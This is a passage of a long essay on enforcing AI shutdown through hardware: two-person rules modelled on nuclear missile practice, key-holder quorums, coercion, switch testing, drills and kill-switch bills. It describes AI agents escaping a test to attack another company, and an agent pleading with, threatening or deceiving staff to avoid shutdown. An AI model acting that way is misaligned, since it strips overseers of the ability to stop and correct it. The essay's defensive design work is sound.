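People can check wiring more easily than the inside of a chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for monitoring AI hardware between parties that distrust each other, uses guards and inspections to confirm that devices are correctly wired and installed, but not to examine the inside of chips. It also doesn't rely solely on tamper-evident seals or hardware signing keys to defend against counterfeits. An escort could similarly confirm that a stop line runs to the right breaker, but would have little chance of spotting a malicious network card.

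### Drives, laptops and maintenance visits

Plugging in a visitor's laptop breaks an air gap for as long as the laptop is connected. The NCSC warns that a single infected laptop can spread malware through a production network. A visitor can also steal data just as easily. With an outgoing limit of 0.2 megabits a second, sending DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights over the network would take a year, but a visitor who could copy them to a drive at one gigabyte a second would need 13 minutes. The site therefore has to block unused ports and search people on the way out. It should also destroy broken disks on the premises or encrypt everything on them, because the weights may otherwise leave on disks sent for repair.

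Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area until automatic screening clears it. They also require people to review at least a sample of what the screening flags. They admit that the best available methods can't reliably catch data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model. Software is easier to check, because staff can verify its signature before bringing the drive near the servers. Technicians should also use laptops that belong to the site and never leave it.

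Maintenance also gives attackers an opening, because staff sometimes switch off alarms that the work would trigger. NCSC advises telling the security team about each planned visit so that it can turn the alarms back on as soon as the work is due to end. The team should also confirm with someone other than the visitor that the job is genuine. Otherwise, an attacker can get staff to switch off the alarms by adding a false entry to the maintenance calendar.

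## Requiring two people, and planning for insiders and coercion

A technician with a valid badge and a real repair to do can still sabotage a machine unless a second person is watching. The US military has applied a two-person rule to nuclear weapons for decades, and its directives and some of the rule's failures are public.

### Two keys, 12 feet apart

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step in the task. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls the areas where this applies "no-lone zones". It is a violation for someone alone in such a zone to have an opportunity to tamper, even if they do nothing.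 A team member may go out of sight, for example into a lavatory, if they can't reach anything important from there.

The Air Force also limits who can pair up. The guard who controls the door can't serve as the second person for someone inside, and two people with only interim certification can't form a team. An unqualified visitor needs a full two-person team as an escort. An AI data centre would need the same limits, because staff would be tempted to count the guard in the corridor as the second person.

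For missile launches, the equipment enforces the two-person rule. Two officers in an underground launch centre have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The National Park Service says a launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes an Air Force officer as saying "One crew can't launch by themselves".

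Blocking a launch is much easier. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), at least two launch centres must normally be able to monitor each missile in their squadron and block its launch. If one centre could launch a missile and no other centre could block it, staff must make the missile safe by hand, with a locked switch or safety pins. A launch command from a single centre must wait at least 30 minutes, to give the others time to notice and block it. The wait suggests that a lone command might eventually work if no other centre responded, so Wiese's officer may have been simplifying. According to Wiese, several centres can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

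Most of these arrangements have a plausible equivalent in a data centre.

| Rule for missiles | Equivalent for AI servers |
|---|---|
| One person can't reach both launch keys | Two reset keys at opposite ends of the hall |
| A second crew elsewhere must agree to a launch | Key holders at another site must approve a restart |
| A lone launch command waits at least 30 minutes | New settings wait before taking effect, and any key holder can object |
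| No person or team may hold all the codes for a launch | The people who can open firmware locks don't hold signing cards |
| Two people inspect the seals on launch equipment at each crew change | Two people inspect breaker panels and write-protect switches at each shift change |
| Before a launch test, people who didn't prepare the site inspect it | Someone outside the repair team checks the locks before the servers restart |

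The U.S. Air Force's (2022) design criteria go further than a two-person rule. They require that, before an authorised launch begins, no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts be enough to launch a missile. The equipment therefore has to withstand a failure by both members of a pair. A reset that two technicians could carry out just by agreeing to do it would not meet that standard.

### Crews who slept with the door open

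Missile launch crews broke the two-person rule for years by sleeping on duty, and the Air Force knowingly ignored it, according to Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher who had been a launch officer in the 1970s. In 1977 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, decided to allow naps because it wanted to manage with fewer crews. To compensate, it stopped keeping the missiles' unlock code in the launch centres, so that a crew would receive the code only with a launch order.

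Blair says that before the change, the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that such a code was never used. Blair was a critic of the Air Force, but he quotes the command's own declassified history when explaining why the service changed the equipment.

The change is a useful model for rules that staff are unlikely to follow perfectly. When two technicians need authorisation from another site to restart an AI system, it matters less if one of them has fallen asleep.

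The current missile rules still let one of the two officers sleep, but only while the codes are locked away and the blast door is secured. Both must be awake if anyone else is in the room, with an exception for certain senior commanders. CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules* reported that in 2013 the Air Force punished two crews for leaving the door open while one officer slept. In one case, an officer admitted having done the same thing "a few" times before. In the other, a maintenance worker walked in, found the deputy commander asleep and reported it. The deputy denied it at first, then confessed and said that her commander had encouraged her to lie.

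These were the only disciplinary cases over blast doors in at least two years, but officials told reporters that other crews had done it without anyone noticing. Earlier in 2013, the Air Force had taken 17 launch officers off duty for retraining. MPR News' *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers* (2013) describes an internal email about how some appeared unwilling to challenge or report colleagues who broke rules. The Air Force said the lapses had never put the security of the nuclear force at risk.

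A second person who won't object provides little protection. In the missile crews, one officer commanded the other, which made objecting harder. An AI operator can pair people who don't report to each other and give them a way to raise lapses with someone outside their own management.

### Dual authorisation at AI companies

For AI companies, the closest equivalent is NIST's dual authorisation control, which Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft SL5 standard. NIST suggests rotating the duty of approving commands among staff to make collusion harder. The two approvers need not be near the machine or each other, so two engineers can comply from home. The control also doesn't require both to understand the command, although NIST's glossary entry on two-person control does.

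Thiergart and colleagues want companies to concentrate on operations involving the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. They also want technical enforcement, such as splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person has all of it. One reason they give is that a private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. They leave open whether any company could defend itself against a determined state without government help in screening staff.

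In May 2025 Anthropic said it was applying more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. It described these controls as protection against thieves who don't work for a state. A rule about access to weights mainly defends against theft, so a company needs separate rules for who may halt, restart or reconfigure a model.

### Three of seven

Suppose that a company gives keys to seven people and that each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, meaning that they would misuse the key willingly or under pressure. Suppose also that the company can reach each of them within an hour half the time. If the holders are independent of one another, the chance that at least k of n people are corrupt (or available) is

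P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

Here p is the chance for each person, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

| Holders needed | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that enough are available within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.00003% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.0000002% | 23% |

Requiring three holders reduces the chance of a corrupt quorum to about 1 in 29,000. But nearly a quarter of the time, three holders won't be available within the hour. That delay is acceptable for a restart but not for a halt, since an agent may be attacking a hospital in the meantime. One person should therefore be able to halt the system, but restarting or reconfiguring it should require several people to agree.

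Letting one person halt the system allows a corrupt holder to halt it wrongly. If every corrupt holder did this once a year, the expected annual cost would be 7 × 1% × $5 million = $350,000, using the earlier figure for a wrongful halt. Requiring two people would avoid nearly all of that cost. But in about 5.5% of emergencies, the company could reach only one holder within the hour. With two urgent halts a year and $10 million of damage for each hour of waiting, these delays would cost about $1.1 million a year. Requiring only one person is therefore better unless a wrongful halt costs more than about $16 million, which it might for an ambulance service.

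The company can improve availability without reducing the quorum. If an on-call rota raised each holder's availability from 50% to 80%, at least three of the seven would be available 99.5% of the time.

### What is known about insiders

The 1% in this calculation is a guess. If the true figure is 10%, the chance of a corrupt quorum is 2.6%, more than 700 times higher than at 1%.

The nuclear record doesn't provide a better number. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, or about 300 a year. The list includes broken equipment as well as security lapses and deliberate violations, so nobody can calculate a rate of insider misconduct from the total. The two blast-door cases in 2013 include only crews that someone reported. The officer who admitted to a few earlier violations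 hadn't been caught for any of them, so the true number could easily be several times higher.

None of the officers in those cases tried to launch a missile or steal a code. The cases are therefore evidence of how often people neglect the two-person rule, but very weak evidence of how often an insider would exploit that neglect. An AI company should expect its staff to neglect the rule often, even if traitors are rare.

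Companies also try to spot dangerous insiders in advance. In a note that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST refers to "compelling evidence" that some kinds of insider crime often follow visible trouble at work, such as disgruntled behaviour or conflicts with colleagues. But most unhappy employees are harmless. If 1% of staff were corrupt, and such signs appeared in 80% of them and in 10% of honest staff, about 93% of the people showing the signs would be honest. The signs may therefore justify a conversation or a temporary change of duties, but they hardly justify an accusation.

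### Four checks and one assumption

The quorum arithmetic assumes that one holder's corruption or mistake is independent of another's. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about, after four successive checks had failed for related reasons.

The plane was supposed to carry two pylons, each holding six cruise missiles with their warheads removed. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff had changed which missiles would go but had not updated their daily work documents. The crew that opened the storage facility collected a pylon from the old list without checking it properly, and its missiles still had their warheads. The crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew should each then have verified them, but none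 followed the procedure. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* reports that the plane's navigator inspected only the pylon under the right wing, which was correctly disarmed. A crew in Louisiana finally checked the other missiles and found the warheads.

If each of four independent checks failed 1% of the time, all four would fail once in 100 million flights. The Defense Science Board suggests that so many people may have skipped the procedure because they shared the belief that no nuclear weapons were involved. It also found confusion about the rules. Some crews didn't think "verify" meant physically looking at the missile.

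Shortcuts had made matters worse over the years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes before any other work began, but crews had started hitching up the trailer before the check was finished. Staff had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. Inspectors had not noticed these changes.

A quorum for an AI system can fail in the same way. If three key holders approve a restart after reading the same incident summary, all three approvals depend on that one document. It would be better for one to read the network logs, another to talk to the technician at the racks and the third to call the companies that the agent attacked.

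Shared loyalties matter as much as shared information. If a tenth of each holder's 1% chance of being corrupted comes from something that would sway all seven at once, such as an order from a manager they have in common, the chance of a corrupt quorum is about 0.1%, or 30 times the earlier figure. If the whole 1% comes from shared causes, the chance is 1%, the same as with a single holder.

A practical rule is that no single manager, employer or building should account for enough holders to form a quorum. If a quorum is three, each should account for at most two. Suppose the seven holders work under four managers, in groups of two, two, two and one, and each manager has a 1% chance of being corrupt and can sway their own staff. Any two corrupt managers could then assemble a quorum, but the chance of having at least two is 0.06%, compared with a 1% chance of a corrupt quorum if one manager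 were in charge of all seven.

### Threats, orders and false stories

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists several ways to attack an AI company through its people, including bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job and using leverage over the organisation itself. It suggests that key staff who could undermine a system's security on their own may eventually need special protection. Where it works, a quorum is a cheaper remedy that removes the reason to threaten any one person.

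| Who applies the pressure | How they could reach several holders | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Threaten several families on the same day | Holders in different places, and a way to call for help unnoticed |
| A superior | Give an order to people who depend on them for their jobs | Holders outside the company |
| A government | Compel everyone within its borders | Holders in more than one country |
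| An AI system | Tell each holder a false story that suits them | Evidence that the system can't alter |

Pressure from a superior is probably the most common kind, and it can be quite mild. The missile commander who encouraged his deputy to lie apparently didn't need to threaten her. An executive who wants a profitable service back before the investigation is finished could ask three employees for their signatures, and each might assume that the others had looked into the risks. At least one holder in every quorum should be someone the executive can't promote or dismiss. With seven holders and three needed, that requires either at least five outside holders or a rule that one of the three signatures must come from outside.

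Having holders in different countries makes it harder for one government to take control of a system, but it also lets a foreign government prevent a restart if enough holders live in its country. If a restart requires three of seven holders, a government would have to stop five from taking part.

Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI system could put pressure on staff too. An agent trying to avoid shutdown might plead with a technician or threaten to publish the technician's private messages. It could also forge evidence that the emergency is over.

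A quorum protects less well against deception than against bribery, because a good lie may convince most of the people who hear it. Suppose a false story has an 80% chance of convincing each of seven holders, independently of the others. The chance that it convinces at least three of them is 99.5%, so requiring three signatures gives almost no protection. If any one holder can press the button to halt the system, the story has to convince all seven to prevent a halt, and the chance of that is 21%. Letting any one holder halt the system is therefore a good defence against a persuasive AI as well as a fast one.

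The same reasoning suggests giving every holder a veto over restarts. The company would tell all seven about a proposed restart, wait for a fixed time, and go ahead only if three had approved and nobody had objected. A false story would then succeed only if all seven believed it. But one corrupt or stubborn holder could block restarts indefinitely, so the company needs a way to overrule an objection, such as a vote by five of the seven. If most of the holders had believed a lie, they would probably overrule the objector too. Before the vote, an investigator outside the group should therefore check the objector's reasons against the facts, without relying on the AI system's own records.

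### Duress codes, delays and secrecy

A duress signal lets someone call for help while appearing to obey. For example, a second PIN might seem to work normally but alert the guards. Duress signals suit a quorum because one holder can summon help for all of them. If each of three threatened holders independently has a 30% chance of risking the signal, there is a 66% chance that at least one will use it.

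A restart is easy to check, however. Someone holding a technician's child can ask for a photograph of the running servers, or see whether the AI is answering questions. If the duress PIN only appears to work, the coercer will soon find out, and frightened staff will know that. The PIN could instead start the system with its outside connections blocked, but that would fool only a coercer who didn't need to use the system.

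A compulsory delay solves part of this problem. If every restart takes effect 12 hours after the holders approve it, a coerced approval looks the same as a genuine one until then, and the police have 12 hours to act. The delay also gives the holders who weren't involved time to object. If four of them each had an independent 50% chance of noticing something wrong and objecting, at least one would object 94% of the time. The coercer has to keep up the threat throughout, which is much harder than keeping it up for ten minutes.

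A 12-hour delay is a minor nuisance to customers when it applies to new weights or permissions, which staff can plan in advance. After a mistaken halt, though, the delay could harm customers more than the halt itself. The company could use a shorter delay, such as the 30 minutes in the missile rules, when restoring exactly the weights and settings that were running before. That leaves less time for a rescue, so the shorter delay should apply only after an outside investigator has confirmed that the halt was a mistake.

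Keeping the holders' names secret makes the holders harder to find. But colleagues will notice who goes to the key room, and an intruder in the company's email could read the invitations. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking that the holders are independent, which is one reason the ceremonies for the internet's root key are public. A company could give the names to an auditor and publish only the number of holders and the kinds of organisation that employ them.

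Choosing the signers at random at the last moment may be more useful than secrecy. If the company draws three of the seven holders shortly before each signing, a coercer who controls three particular people has a 1 in 35 chance that the draw picks all of them. The company must not draw again whenever someone fails to turn up, because holders under the coercer's control could stay away until all three were picked, and the chance of that happening within ten draws is about 25%. The holders also need to be nearly always available, since illness in any of the three could delay a signing.

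### Does presence make coercion harder?

If holders can approve a restart from home, a criminal can stand beside one of them and threaten them until they do it. Requiring holders to come to the data centre protects against this kind of violence, because the attacker has to stay close to the victim. Holders pass guards and cameras and then sit in a room with other people, where the criminal can't follow, and they have several chances to ask for help.

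Requiring physical presence does much less against blackmail or a threat to someone's family. A technician under such pressure can walk in alone with a valid badge and a plausible excuse, and the attacker may be in another country.

Requiring presence also makes it easier for an attacker to work out whom to approach. Anyone can watch the car park at night and see which technicians arrive, and on a given shift only two people may be able to reach the machines. Rotating shifts gives limited protection, because two corrupt technicians can wait until they work together. Earlier figures suggest that keeping a pair on site day and night takes about ten people. With three shifts a day and random pairing, any given pair would work together about 24 times a year. If each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two of the ten are is 0.43%, about 125 times the chance of a corrupt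 quorum in the three-of-seven arrangement.

Requiring physical presence probably makes coercion harder when the people at the machines can't authorise anything themselves, and easier when they can. If a pair on site has to carry out the restart and three of seven holders elsewhere have to approve it, an attacker must control both groups. With the figures above, the chance that both groups are corrupt is about 1 in 7 million if the groups are independent. A shared employer would make it far more likely, so at least some of the holders should work for a different organisation.

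The on-site pair can still do physical damage, cut the power or steal a disk without anybody's approval. Encrypting the disks makes a stolen one less useful. The company has to accept some risk of wrongful halts because it wants technicians to be able to stop the system. A pair could also try to bypass the authorisation by rewiring a breaker or replacing a lock, so two people from a different team should inspect that equipment regularly and without warning.

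## Testing the controls and meeting legal demands

A stop button can fail without any sign, whereas staff soon notice a failed server because its work stops. The wire from the button to the breaker may have corroded, or a technician may have disconnected it during a repair and forgotten to reconnect it. The button will look normal, so staff may not discover the fault until they press it in an emergency.

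### How often to test a switch

Industrial safety engineers look for such hidden failures with proof tests, in which someone operates the control and checks that it does its job. If a switch suffers λ hidden failures a year and staff test it every T years, the average chance that it fails when somebody needs it is

P ≈ λT/2

If a switch has λ hidden failures a year and is tested every T years, the chance that it has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next. An emergency at a random moment falls, on average, halfway between tests, when that chance is about λT/2. Suppose that a switch has 0.02 hidden failures a year, or one every 50 years.

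| Time between tests | Average chance of failure | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 1% | 2% |
| 10 years | 9.4% | 18% |

The simple formula would give 10% for the last row, but it overstates the risk over long intervals. The exact expression is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

A site with 200 racks may have 200 switches. With yearly tests, each switch has a 1% chance of being dead at any given moment, so an average of two will be dead, and the chance that all 200 work is 13%. Quarterly tests raise that chance to 61%. Technicians should therefore expect an occasional dead switch and know which breaker to open instead.

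The formula also assumes that the test finds every failure. Pressing a button while its breaker is disconnected checks the button and the wiring but not the breaker. If a quarterly test of this kind finds 70% of failures, the other 30% accumulate at 0.006 a year until someone opens the breaker. If nobody does so for ten years, they add 0.006 × 10/2 = 3% to the average chance of failure, bringing it to about 3.2%. A complete test once a year would be better, with an average of 1%.

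Tests can also disable the switch. If a technician leaves the wire disconnected after one test in a hundred, the switch won't work until the next test. This adds one percentage point to the chance that the switch fails when needed, however often staff test it, so quarterly testing would give 1.25% instead of 0.25%. Having a second person check the wiring after each test takes a few minutes and removes most of this risk.

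The best interval depends on what a test costs. Let m be the cost of one test, f_e the number of urgent halts a year, and F the extra loss when the switch fails. The yearly cost of failures and tests together is lowest when

T = √(2m / (λ · f_e · F))

The earlier halt example assumed two urgent halts a year and $10 million of damage an hour. If a dead switch delays a halt by an hour, the company should test the switch every three months when each test costs $12,500, every six months at $50,000, and once a year at $200,000. Most of that cost is probably interrupted work. Cheaper tests would justify testing more often, which would make the switch more reliable.

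A switch's failure rate is hard to estimate from its own test record. If one switch has passed every test for ten years, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 failures a year, at 95% confidence. If 200 similar switches have passed every test for five years, the upper limit falls to 0.003 failures a year per switch. Operators should therefore pool their records across sites, and manufacturers could pool them across customers.

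A second way of halting the system helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. If a remote command and a local switch each fail 1% of the time independently, both fail roughly once in 10,000 emergencies. If a tenth of the failures affect both, both fail about once in 1,000 emergencies. The stop line described earlier and the button on the wall can fail together because they trip the same breakers.

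### What a drill should measure

People are probably less reliable than the switch. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff had a working way to stop their test and decided not to use it. A proof test can't reveal that kind of failure, but a drill might, if staff have to carry out every step from the first alert to the confirmed halt.

| Measurement | How to take it | A result that needs attention |
|---|---|---|
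| Time to halt | Record detection, verification, decision, travel, entry, action and confirmation separately | Getting through the doors took 20 minutes instead of 5 |
| Steps that failed | An observer follows the team with the written procedure | The list of customers and racks was out of date |
| Wrongful halts | Include false alarms, and check which machines went off | The team switched off a neighbour's racks |
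| Blocked remote attempts | Security testers try to reset, restart and reconfigure the system from outside | Any attempt succeeded |

If a test includes no false alarms, a team can get a perfect score by immediately halting everything. But halting on a false alarm isn't always a mistake. Under OpenAI's rule, staff should pause if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The observer should therefore check whether the team overlooked evidence that the alarm was false, and record the disruption the halt would have caused.

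The remote attempts help to estimate b, the share of wrongful commands that a presence requirement blocks. The testers should work through a list of routes, because fifty failed attempts on one route are little evidence that the others are secure. The list would include the management controllers, remote consoles, the scheduler, the software that distributes updates, and a plausible support ticket asking a technician to release a stop. The support ticket takes little effort to try and is quite likely to work.

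Drills are mainly useful for finding broken steps, which staff can then fix and test again. They can't establish that failures are very rare. After 20 successful drills in a row, the true chance of failure could still be 14%, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

Some drills should be unannounced and at night. The plans should be stored where the AI system can't read them, because an agent with access to the schedule could tell a drill from a real attempt to stop it. Staff may come to assume that every alarm is a drill, so they should treat each one as real unless the person running the drill calls it off.

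### Testing without stopping the site

A new hall is the easiest to test. Before customers move in, the operator can press the emergency power-off with every server running and see what stays on. Afterwards, staff can test one rack at a time:

1. Tell the scheduler to move the rack's work elsewhere and send it nothing new.
2. Halt the rack with the control under test, and time it.
3. Check at the rack that the fans have stopped, and check elsewhere that no replacement has started on it.
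4. Try to switch the rack back on remotely, which should fail.
5. Reset the rack by hand, restart it and return it to service.

Testing 200 racks in a quarter means doing about 15 a week. Where a rack has two power feeds, a technician can also open one breaker at a time while the rack runs on the other feed. It is still wise to move the rack's work elsewhere first, in case the other feed is dead. This method doesn't test whether opening both breakers stops the rack, so staff also need to open both together occasionally.

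Staff can't fully test a hall-wide button without stopping the hall. Every quarter, they can isolate the breakers so that they stay closed, press the button and check that the signal arrives. They can then test opening the breakers during a planned maintenance shutdown. If a company never plans such a shutdown, it will rely on breakers that nobody has opened for years.

### Power-offs in London and Strasbourg

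On 27 May 2017, British Airways lost power at a data centre near Heathrow and cancelled flights for about 75,000 passengers over a holiday weekend. Willie Walsh, the head of the airline's parent company, said that an engineer had disconnected a power supply and that most of the damage came from a surge when the power returned. According to Walsh, the engineer had permission to be on site but not to do what he did. The company put the cost at about £80 million.

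A presence requirement would not have helped at British Airways, since the engineer was in the building for a legitimate reason. A second person who understood the work might have helped. The accident is also a reason for drills to cover switching on as carefully as switching off, because restoring the power did most of the damage.

On 10 March 2021, a fire destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud. The local fire service later reported that the site had no single cut-off for its electricity, and that isolating the supply took about three hours. The earlier time budget allowed five minutes for this step. If staff have never tried to cut all the power at a site, it may have a similar problem that they don't know about.

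### What lawmakers are asking for

By early December 2026, several governments had considered kill switches for AI, but none of the measures below clearly requires anyone to be at the machines.

| Measure | Status | What it asks for | Is presence required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | In a House committee | The ability to stop a model, and obedience to federal orders | No |
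| US AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate | A way for people to shut a system down | Apparently not |
| UK amendment NC12 | Not law, and the government opposes the idea | Shutdown equipment, secure channels and exercises at data centres | No |
| California executive order | Signed on 18 September 2026 | Progress towards a kill switch | Its announced aim leaves this open |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet in application | A stop button "or a similar procedure" for high-risk systems | No |

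Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, although President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if they won, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

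The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving essential work to a backup.

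The department could issue an order once it had determined that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system, or someone else, sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism.
- The system escaped control, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

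After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its logs, tell users, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance, which it may do by on-site inspection, among other methods. An inspector at the racks could see that they are off. Only the inspection would involve physical presence, since the company could carry out the order remotely.

The duty to preserve evidence affects which controls a company can use. It could lock away the key holders' cards, but erasing the key to its encrypted weights would violate the duty. The logs should already be on another computer in case staff have to cut the power.

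Companies that break the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger maximum equals the average daily revenue from a model that brings in $7.3 billion a year. The government could also ask a court to intervene. A company can ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

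The bill is weaker on testing. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not require drills or set a time limit for a shutdown. It also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests never discovers the defect, so the 30 days never begin, though the allowance seems fair to a company that finds a broken switch in a quarterly test. Requiring proof tests at fixed intervals would close this gap. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law, but the voluntary standards for shutting systems down are not due until 180 days after.

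The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack on Hugging Face began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's critics could answer that the agents had left the test once they were attacking another company, and the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could resolve this by covering any test that affects outsiders.

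In September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, would direct NIST to write standards for tracking AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access. Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to kill switches. Giella reports that Gates told NBC News that no AI system yet seizes computers by itself and resists being switched off. OpenAI's agents did take over computers in July, but the company could still shut the agents down once it tried. Monitoring would have helped more than a better switch in that case, though a switch may be harder to add once it is needed.

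### Britain's amendment and the government's objection

The Labour MP Alex Sobel, backed by 11 other MPs from several parties, proposed a new clause, NC12, for Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause, set out in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it runs, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the system was helping to compromise computer networks and posed a catastrophic risk.

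The clause comes much closer than the American bill to describing a working control. Regulations would have to cover four things at data centres used for AI:

- the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
- secure channels for receiving the minister's order
- regular emergency exercises
- a review, including measures to prevent a repeat, before the data centre may resume

The last item resembles the factory rule that a stop stays in effect until someone deliberately resets it. The regulations could also let officials themselves close the premises or turn systems off if they believed an operator was breaking the rules. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

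If officials lock the building, technicians can't reach the racks to confirm a halt, keep the cooling on or protect the logs. Officials who try to switch off equipment themselves may open the wrong breaker or start the generators. An operator should agree with the authorities beforehand on who will accompany officials on site, and include the authorities in at least one exercise.

As drafted, the power covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. That is doubtful, because a model still in development would not be available to anyone outside the company. The power would probably not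 have covered OpenAI's unreleased model either.

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House of Commons considered NC12 among many other amendments on 16 June. A Liberal Democrat proposal in the same debate would have made operators test their systems regularly and document the results. By September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones was proposing emergency shutdown powers in the House of Lords and calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

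The government rejected the idea that month. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that even if Britain blocked access to a model, people in other countries could still develop or misuse it. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC report, adds that the government's opposition makes the proposal unlikely to become law.

The objection is right about a model running in another country, but less convincing about an agent running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals, because switching off that data centre would stop at least those copies. The government seems to have responded to a proposal to block access, but NC12 also covers shutting down hardware.

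Ministers took a different approach with an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is intended to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever they are. Inspectors could then presumably ask for the results of shutdown drills.

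### California and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September aims, according to its announcement, to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". That wording suggests the switch has yet to be defined. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among recent proposals to require a kill switch.

Federal law might limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but kill switches are not among the areas listed. Broadband Breakfast reports that a later outline would let states keep stronger protections, and that Lieu would reject a bill that prevented states from going further. For now, an operator in California should probably design for both state and federal requirements.

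Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run essential infrastructure, to make human oversight possible. The overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

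A button on a screen would meet this requirement, even if the overseer were in another city. Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that two qualified people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, before anyone acts on it. The two people need not be in the same place.

The emphasis on a safe state is useful for designers elsewhere. Cutting power to a rack that controls a water plant could be more dangerous than leaving the rack running, so the plant needs a backup that takes over first. ISO's emergency-stop standard allows a shutdown sequence for a similar reason.

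### Who may order a halt

Even if a shutdown switch works, someone must have the authority to order its use. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when it would be justified.

The export control order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June had already raised these questions. The Commerce Department had told the company to cut off only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to cut off everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises another Lawfare article, in which Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI on national security grounds, but no coherent legal framework for when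 to use it or by what standard.

The episode also shows the value of being able to suspend a single account, country or use. A company without such controls may have to shut down its system worldwide to comply with even a limited order.

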